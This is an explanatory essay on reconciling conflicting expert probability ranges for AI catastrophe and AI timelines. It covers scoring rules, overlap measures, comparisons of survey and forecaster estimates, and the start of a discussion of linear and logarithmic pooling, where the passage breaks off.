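# What to do when expert probability ranges on AI risk are mutually inconsistent

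## What a probability range means and when two ranges conflict

Researchers, forecasters and company heads publish probabilities that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, and ranges of years in which they expect AI to reach some level of ability. These estimates often don't overlap. For example, one expert's latest likely year may come before another's earliest, or one group's probability may be more than a hundred times another's. A reader who has to plan around such figures needs a way to decide what to believe.

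### Credence, odds and scores

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a statement. Someone who thinks it is as likely to rain tomorrow as not has a credence of 50% that it will rain. Under Bayesian epistemology, the standard theory of credences, people should start from a prior credence and revise it as evidence comes in. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have, and a test that comes up positive ten times as often for people with the disease as for people without it. A positive result raises the credence that a person has the disease from 0.1% to about 1%.

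The arithmetic is easier in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, p/(1−p). The patient starts at odds of 1 to 999, and the test multiplies them by ten to give 10 to 999, a probability of 0.99%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at 50% and negative below it, and each positive test of this strength adds about 2.3 to them. On this scale, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 50% to 91%, because both take the same evidence. This will matter for AI risk because many of the disputed probabilities are small.

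One test of forecasters is whether they are calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time and their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every day of the year the average chance of rain will be calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day.

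A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best by stating what she believes. The obvious rule, which pays her the probability she gave to the actual outcome, is not proper. In Neyman's example, a forecaster believes tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, she expects 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects 0.70, so she does better by exaggerating.

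The best-known is the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write it as a penalty, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It is easy to see why honesty pays. If the forecaster's real credence is q, her expected penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

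She cannot change q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when she states p = q. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is much harsher than the Brier score on people who gave a tiny probability to something that then occurred. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The choice matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

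### Three things called a range

When an expert gives 2027–2037 as a 90% range for some AI milestone, we will eventually learn whether the actual date falls within it. If the expert gives a full distribution over dates, we can score the forecast more finely with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to every possible cut-off ("by 2030?", "by 2031?" and so on) and adds up the results.

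A range for the probability of a one-off event looks like a range for a measurable quantity but works differently. If an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe between 5% and 20%, no outcome can fall inside or outside that range. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) made the general point that once people have observed an event, its probability is one or zero. Researchers still ask for such ranges. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and for a 90% interval around that probability. The 90% could sensibly refer to at least three things.

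The range may express an imprecise belief, one that a set of probability functions represents better than any single function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out this view and compares the set to a committee in which every member has a definite opinion. With a range of 5% to 20%, the members' opinions run from 5% to 20%, and the person has no further ground for siding with any of them. This differs from having a definite credence but having trouble identifying it.

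Imprecise beliefs are hard to score even in principle. If a forecaster's belief about rain is the whole interval from 50% to 70%, ordinary scoring rules cannot reward her for reporting exactly that interval, and several impossibility theorems rule out the obvious extensions. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) offers a solution. The decision-maker first announces how likely they are to use each of several methods for turning the interval into a decision, such as averaging it or planning for the worst case. The forecaster's score then depends on a random draw among those methods. This restores the incentive to be honest, but it requires a decision-maker to take part from the start, and expert surveys don't include one.

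A range can also be an expert's guess about their own future opinion. For example, an expert might put the risk at 10% now and think their estimate will probably be between 4% and 20% after a month of study. The expert could test this kind of range by doing the month of study.

A range may also show how much the credence depends on assumptions. Pearl's example is a coin from a crooked gambler's basement. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the coin is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. The credence in heads is exactly 50%, the same as for a fair coin, so the two are equivalent for a single bet. But the coin is reasonably likely to have a bias that, if known, would move the credence to 40% or 60%, so the range is 40–60%. A coin from someone's pocket is so unlikely to have such a bias that the range shrinks almost to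 a point.

The last two readings are distinct, even though more study would check the assumptions. Pearl uses a medical case to argue this. A patient arrives at a specialist clinic where 10% of patients turn out to have stomach cancer, and refuses to answer questions. The doctor now expects no further change of mind, but is no surer of the 10% than before. The range of opinions someone expects to hold later can be narrow because they can't learn more for now, while the range produced by different assumptions stays as wide as before. Much of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is plausibly of this sort, because a month of reading won't reveal how governments will behave in a crisis that hasn't started.

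In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends another pair of bounds. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "Plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. If a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6, though someone who extrapolates from the visible faces would put the probability at 1/3. Lohn worries that one number can hide very different amounts of ignorance. A 25% credence in catastrophe might come from an expert with 25% certainty for and 75% against, or from one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance.

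The worry is a good one, but these bounds are not interchangeable with Pearl's. Pearl imagines a faulty machine that makes 49% of its coins double-headed, 49% double-tailed and the rest fair. Someone who knows these proportions is not ignorant in the relevant sense, so Belief and Plausibility for heads are both 50%. The range that shows dependence on assumptions runs from 0% to 100%. Two careful people could therefore give 50% and 0% to 100% for the same coin without disagreeing.

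How two non-overlapping probability ranges conflict therefore depends on what the experts meant by them. If both ranges express imprecise beliefs, the experts disagree about as sharply as they could, because every probability one finds plausible lies outside the other's range. If both ranges show how an estimate depends on assumptions, each expert may have held fixed the assumption that the other varied.

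"Range" can also mean the spread of single estimates within a group. Kauk compared the language models with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. Each researcher gave one number, and some may have been very sure of it, so this range doesn't describe any one researcher's uncertainty. A group can also agree closely while all its members are unsure. Kauk's newer models gave answers closer together than the older ones did (a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, against 5.5), but the upper bounds of their stated intervals were higher. Close agreement may also be weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo shared training data, including published polls of experts.

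### Disjoint ranges and degrees of overlap

Two ranges are disjoint if they have no value in common. At most one of them can contain the truth, and both may miss it. This holds only if they answer the same question. Kauk's question has no end date and counts permanent disempowerment, so an expert could give it 15% and extinction by 2100 only 2% without contradiction.

Whether two ranges overlap also depends on how much probability each is meant to contain, so a report that two experts' ranges "do not overlap" is hard to interpret without that level. Suppose two experts have normal (bell-shaped) distributions for the date of a milestone, centred on 2032 and 2038, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Their 50% ranges are 2030–2034 and 2036–2040, which are disjoint. The 90% ranges from the same distributions are roughly 2027–2037 and 2033–2043, which share four years. In general, central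 ranges from two normal distributions are disjoint when the distance between the centres exceeds z times the sum of the standard deviations, with z = 0.67 for 50% ranges, 1.64 for 90% and 2.58 for 99%.

A graded measure avoids the all-or-nothing verdict. The Bhattacharyya coefficient multiplies the two probability densities f and g at each point, takes the square root and adds up the results:

BC = ∫ √(f(x) g(x)) dx.

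It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when there is no value to which both give any probability. For two normal distributions with standard deviations s and t, and centres a distance d apart, it has a closed form:

BC = √(2st / (s² + t²)) × exp(−d² / (4(s² + t²))).

The coefficient for the experts six years apart is 0.61. With equal standard deviations, the 90% ranges no longer overlap when the coefficient is below about 0.26. Penn (2026) uses the coefficient in *bayprior*, a software package for planning clinical trials, to check whether experts agree well enough for an analyst to merge their opinions, and warns that merging at low overlap may hide a real disagreement. In Penn's made-up cancer trial, one clinician expects a response rate of 30% and another 42%, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 points. The normal formula gives an overlap of about 0.79, which Penn considers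 high enough to merge their opinions.

A weakness of the coefficient is that it does not separate disagreement about the answer from disagreement about how sure to be. Two experts who both centre on 2032, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 years, score only 0.44. That is lower than the score for the pair six years apart, even though one expert's range lies wholly inside the other's.

### The date case and the catastrophe case

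We use two examples throughout. In the date example, expert A's 90% range for a milestone is 2027–2037 and expert B's is 2047–2057. Both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 3 years, centred on 2032 for A and 2052 for B. The overlap between the distributions is exp(−400/72), or about 0.004, and the ranges stay disjoint up to the 99.9% level. If the milestone came in 2034, A's continuous ranked probability score would be about 1.2 years and B's about 16.3, where lower is better. One such conflict proves little about either expert, but two calibrated forecasters can give disjoint 90% ranges on at most a fifth of their questions.

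The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but it strongly affects the result. Under it, A gives B's whole range a probability of about one in 3.5 million. But A's 90% range commits A only to a 5% chance of a date after 2037, and a real expert would probably spread that 5% over many decades and keep some of it for "never".

In the catastrophe case, at the end of an eight-week debate in 2023, the median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among sceptical participants and 20% among concerned ones. Existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that keeps the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Two different single numbers never overlap, so what matters is how far apart these medians are.

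| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.12% | 20% |
| Odds | 1 to 832 | 1 to 4 |
| Log-odds | −6.72 | −1.39 |
| Brier penalty if there is no catastrophe | 0.0000014 | 0.04 |
| Brier penalty if there is one | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Logarithmic penalty if there is no catastrophe | 0.001 | 0.22 |
| Logarithmic penalty if there is one | 6.73 | 1.61 |

The gap is about 20 percentage points, but in odds it is a factor of 208. Raising the sceptical figure to 20% would therefore require evidence as strong as two or three of Neyman's positive tests in a row. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, which for a yes-or-no event is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)), is a poor guide here. It comes to 0.91, close to full agreement, because both groups think catastrophe probably will not happen. Log-odds suit the case better because the groups disagree only about how unlikely catastrophe is.

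Waiting will not settle the matter either. Suppose an observer starts out undecided between the two figures and sees no catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so the observer's confidence in the sceptics' figure would rise only from 50% to 56%. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the concerned group's figure, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

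A reader could do five things with either pair of estimates. They could pool the estimates by averaging the experts' probabilities with a fixed formula. They could treat the estimates as data and use them to update their own prior, as a doctor does with test results. They could conclude that at least one of the experts is miscalibrated and try to find out which. They could widen their own range until it covers both estimates. Finally, they could keep the estimates separate and study the reasons for the disagreement.

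## How far apart published estimates of AI risk and AI timelines are

Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from well under 1% to 99.99%. Forecasts of when AI will be able to match human professionals range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people answered different questions, or answered the same question in a different form.

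### Estimates of catastrophe

The largest sample is the group of AI researchers with whom Kauk compared the language models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports their answers to a 2023 survey of authors at leading AI conferences. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

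The Forecasting Research Institute ran several of the other exercises. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists who had proved accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. A summary that Hadshar co-wrote with the institute gives the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. These figures are dated, because the forecasters stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT came out. The figures in the catastrophe case come from the institute's 2023 follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which had 22 participants who disagreed strongly from the start.

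Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid, with AI that matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

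The panel's unconditional medians are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) includes these figures for comparison and introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading language models that each search the web and then submit their own probabilities. In September 2026 the median of the four was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

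Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause over the next five years if nobody took new measures against it. They gave "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, cyberattack or weapons design, the highest chance of causing catastrophic harm, at 21.5% on average.

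Individuals mostly give their estimates in interviews and posts. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several for the probability of doom: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 10–20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover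 within three years.

| Source | Date | Sample | Event | Horizon | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, in Hadshar | June–October 2022 | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Medians 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts) | Highest superforecaster about 100 billion times the lowest, zeros aside |
| Adversarial collaboration, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2023 | 11 sceptical and 11 concerned participants | AI causes extinction or a lasting collapse | 2100 | Medians 0.12% (sceptical) and 20% (concerned) | The two medians |
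| 2023 survey, in Kauk | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Middle 90% of answers: 0–70% |
| Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% | 95% confidence interval for the mean: 16.9–26.4% |
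| Panel wave 9, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 5% | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| AIRO, Forecasting Research Institute | September 2026 | 4 language models | AI is the proximate cause of the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2050 | Median 6% | 1.5–7.5% |
| Amodei, in Scribner | Reported September 2026 | One person | "Catastrophic outcome" | None | None | 10–25% |
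| Hinton, in Scribner | August 2026 | One person | "Doom" | None | None | 10–20% |
| Yampolskiy, in Scribner | Reported September 2026 | One person | "Doom" | None | 99.99% | None |
| Hubinger, in Harford | September 2026 | One person | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | None |
| Christiano, in Forbes Australia | November 2026 | One person | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | None |

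The last column mixes several kinds of spread. The Delphi interval of 16.9–26.4% shows how precisely the study measured an average, and would be narrow in any large sample, however much the experts disagreed. Amodei's 10–25% is one person's range. The panel's 2% and 10% are answers to two different questions, so they don't form a range.

As stated, several of these ranges do not overlap. Amodei's and Hinton's ranges, which both start at 10%, and the whole Delphi interval are above the highest of AIRO's four models. The researchers' range is so wide that it overlaps with everything except Yampolskiy's figure, even though the researchers disagree with one another.

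*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result gives no figure for the table, because support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely the respondents think catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% might favour a slowdown because so much is at stake, while one who puts it at 20% might oppose it because it would only hand the lead to less careful developers.

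### Estimates of dates

The eighth wave of LEAP, in April and May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

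The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach successive milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group reported that in August a third member, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

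In November the group moved its dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change mainly to an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, largely because AI is helping with the work. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the best human researchers without AI. It gives a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a similar chance, provisionally 65%, of "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, arriving before 2028.

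| Source | Date | Sample | Event | Horizon or condition | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel wave 8, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Given that it happens before 2100 | 2050 | Quartiles 2039 and 2065 |
| Same wave | April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 | None |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Two authors | Automated Coder | None stated | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | The two medians |
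| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | One author | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The group's authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | The group's authors | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Around the start of 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |
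| Legg, in Digg | November 2026 | One person | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Before 2028 | 65% before 2028 |

Halstead's middle 50% range for the Automated Coder ends before 2035, and the panel's for AGI starts in 2039, so the two don't overlap. Their 90% ranges probably would, because the typical panellist gives a 25% chance of AGI before 2039. The ranges also concern different milestones, since an AI that can replace software engineers might not be able to replace lawyers.

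### Do the estimates concern the same thing?

An event can't be more likely than a wider event that includes it, and it can't be more likely to happen by 2036 than by 2050. So when two estimates differ, the definitions may explain the gap if the higher probability is for the wider event or the later deadline. If it is for the narrower event or the earlier deadline, the definitions make the conflict worse.

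Most of the conflict between the Delphi study and the panel disappears when similar questions are compared. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI would cause 1 million deaths or a $100 billion loss by late 2030. The panel's experts gave 0.3% by 2030, about 90 times lower in odds, but their question was about the death of 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people. The panel also answered a question much closer to the Delphi one, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, not far from the Delphi study's 21.5%.

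The match is only rough, because fifty deaths is a much lower bar than 1 million and the Delphi definition also counts intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

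Estimates by named individuals are the hardest to check. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The event being estimated can also change when others repeat a number. Scribner describes Amodei's estimate as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. AI experts in the tournament gave extinction a 3% chance, so Amodei's 25% is a large disagreement if he meant extinction and possibly a small one if he meant something much broader.

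The same people give different estimates when the definition of catastrophe changes. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 0.38% probability to extinction from AI by 2100, but 2.13% to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers checked the effect of their strict definition of existential catastrophe by also asking for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic answered 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. These answers differ by a factor of about 47 in odds, compared with 208 under the strict definition. The two groups are therefore closer on mass death than on existential catastrophe as strictly defined, though still very far apart.

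Experts who answer different questions can also appear to agree when they don't. The median AI researcher in 2023 and the median LEAP expert in 2026 both answered 5%, but only the LEAP question has an end date and counts catastrophes from which humanity recovers. The end date probably matters less than it seems to, since Grace and colleagues also asked a version limited to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

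Conditions matter most for the dates. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by 80% gives an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is then in the late 2050s, so 2050 is about eight years too early as the panel's best guess. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians as if they came from one person. The 2050 date also refers to when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, and experts might argue for years about whether a system qualifies.

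The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition that has the opposite effect. The group adopted this rule only in August 2026. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its previous materials implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, while some of its authors were assuming there would be none. So the dates it published before then may not have been comparable even with one another.

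### Wording and format

The largest effect of answer format appeared in an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. Members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as a lightning strike. The medians differ by a factor of 750,000. In log-odds, that gap is about two and a half times the one between the sceptical and concerned groups in the catastrophe case.

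This is a reason to distrust small probabilities from the public, but the implications for experts are less clear. The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so we can't tell which had the effect. Superforecasters in particular have had years of practice with numerical probabilities. But examples may affect experts too. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, and that list may have influenced the AI experts' median of 3%.

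Researchers who answer in years are sensitive to wording too. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the second date should not be later than the first. A job also involves deciding which tasks to do and fitting them together, but that seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. The word "occupation" probably makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon, that seem hard to automate.

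The gap is more than three times the 20 years between the two experts in the date case. A difference of a few decades between two surveys is therefore weak evidence of disagreement unless both used the same wording.

The risk question has a similar anomaly. When Grace and colleagues narrowed it to extinction or disempowerment caused by a human failure to control advanced AI, the median estimate rose from 5% to 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it. Perhaps the estimate rose because the wording suggested a specific way for things to go wrong.

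One misleading figure came from a reporting error. In the first wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that these are different quantities. Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and otherwise expects no one to. Both should answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now give the figure as a predicted share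 of panellists.

The error still matters to anyone using the ninth wave, because combining its 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress into one figure requires a probability for each scenario, and the predicted shares don't supply those. Even the slow scenario includes some progress. In the first wave's version, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours.

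### Who answered, and when

Surveys differ in whom they count as experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier wave of the panel in which the 277 experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Most of them would not have qualified for a survey of authors at AI conferences. However, the panellists took some care over their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median time of 44 minutes for one survey, and the panellists wrote over 460,000 words of reasons in the first three waves.

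People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Only 17% of the researchers invited to the 2022 edition of the AI authors' survey replied, so the views of the rest could in principle put the true median almost anywhere. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Self-selection could explain part of the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, but nobody knows how much, because studying the subject may also make people concerned.

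The adversarial collaboration recruited 11 people because they were worried about AI and 11 because they were not. Its factor of 208 therefore shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how common either view is. In the tournament, which did not select people for their views on AI, the two medians differed by a factor of about eight in odds.

Relying on forecasters with good records doesn't settle the question either. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25% in the same year as the tournament. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that the group had thought about the question for longer than the tournament's superforecasters and knew more about the technology. The commenter also thought that the two events were hard to compare, but that the gap was too large for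 definitions to explain. That seems to me only partly right. Under the ordering test, 25% for takeover and 0.38% for extinction are compatible because a takeover need not kill anyone, but a person who held both estimates would have to think a takeover very unlikely to cause extinction.

Estimates also depend on when they were made. AIRO updates every week, and its figure for 2050 was 6% at launch but under 5% when Harford wrote about it. The panel gave its dates six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which greatly changed the AI Futures authors' forecasts. A new wave might bring the panel closer to them, but its past changes suggest that the shift would be small. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their forecast of AI's impact in 2040 by an average of 0.20 points on a ten-level scale, and the superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39.

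### The conflicts that remain

The gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe remains after every check. Both groups answered the same question at the same time, using a definition that the organisers had specified, and after weeks of discussion. A looser definition narrows the gap but does not close it. The way the organisers recruited participants limits only what we can infer about how many other people hold each view.

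Yampolskiy's estimate also conflicts with those of most AI researchers. The 2023 survey is the fairest comparison because its question was similarly broad and open-ended. Even a researcher at the survey's 95th percentile, who answered 70%, gives odds over 4,000 times lower than his.

Hubinger's disagreement with the panel is smaller but easier to establish. If AI kills all humans within a decade, it will also have killed more than 10% of them by 2050, so anyone who gives the first event more than 10% must give the second more than 10% too. The median LEAP expert gives the second event 2%, and the highest estimate from AIRO's four models is 7.5%. Here the differences in event and horizon can only make the conflict worse. Part of the conflict may come from different timelines. The median expert's figure for 2050 rises from 2% to 5% if AI progress is rapid, and Hubinger may be more confident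 that progress will be rapid.

The panel and AIRO disagree on nearly the same question. AIRO's models give 6% by 2050, which in odds is about three times the panel's 2%. The conflict is mild, because AIRO's figure can change by a percentage point or more within weeks.

The panel and the AI Futures Project remain far apart on dates. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, while the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is also the higher bar, since it has to match the best experts at virtually everything. Lifland and colleagues assume no slowdown, which could reconcile the two forecasts only if a slowdown is likely. At the middle of their range, 50%, an overall chance of no more than 20% would require at least a 60% probability of a deliberate slowdown before 2028, and the slowdown would have to last until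 2039. High costs or arguments over the definition could also delay the panel's verdict, but are unlikely to delay it by eleven years. An AI takeover, which Lifland and colleagues consider a serious possibility, might prevent the panel from ever reaching a verdict.

The division between the two camps has changed since 2022. Experts and superforecasters now give almost the same date for AGI, 2050 and 2047 respectively, even though Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the past 18 months of progress more than experts had. The widest gap in dates is now between this broad panel and a few people, such as Legg and the AI Futures authors, who work on advanced AI or on forecasting it full time.

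## Combining the ranges by linear or logarithmic pooling

The most common way to deal with conflicting forecasts is to average them. Clemen and Winkler (1999) note in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis* that expert judgement is particularly valuable where hard data are scarce, and that an analyst with several experts needs some method of combining their judgements. A formula for combining them is called a pool. The two standard pools, linear and logarithmic, usually give similar answers, but their answers differ sixfold in the catastrophe case.

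### Why combine the estimates at all

Averaging works because errors partly cancel. Suppose n experts forecast a date, and each one's error has variance v. If the errors are uncorrelated, the error of the average forecast has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v(r + (1 − r)/n), which never falls below rv. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging two forecasts removes a quarter of the variance, and averaging a thousand removes about half. AI experts read the same papers and talk to each other, so their errors are probably correlated, and adding more experts soon helps very little.

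Averaging also has a benefit that doesn't depend on the correlation. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. In the date case, suppose the milestone arrives in 2034. A's central date is off by 2 years and B's by 18, so their average squared error is 164. The midpoint, 2042, is off by 8 years, a squared error of 64. The difference of 100 is the variance of the two central dates, so it is the same whatever the true date is.

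This only shows that the average beats an expert picked at random. A reader who happened to pick A would have done much better than the midpoint. But relying on A alone gives B zero weight, which needs a reason, such as A's better record or a visible mistake in B's argument. Without one, readers will probably pick whichever expert already agrees with them.

### The two formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities:

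p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. For each outcome j,

p(j) = c × p₁(j)^w₁ × p₂(j)^w₂ × … × pₙ(j)^wₙ,

where c is the rescaling constant. For a yes-or-no event this is the same as averaging the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)).

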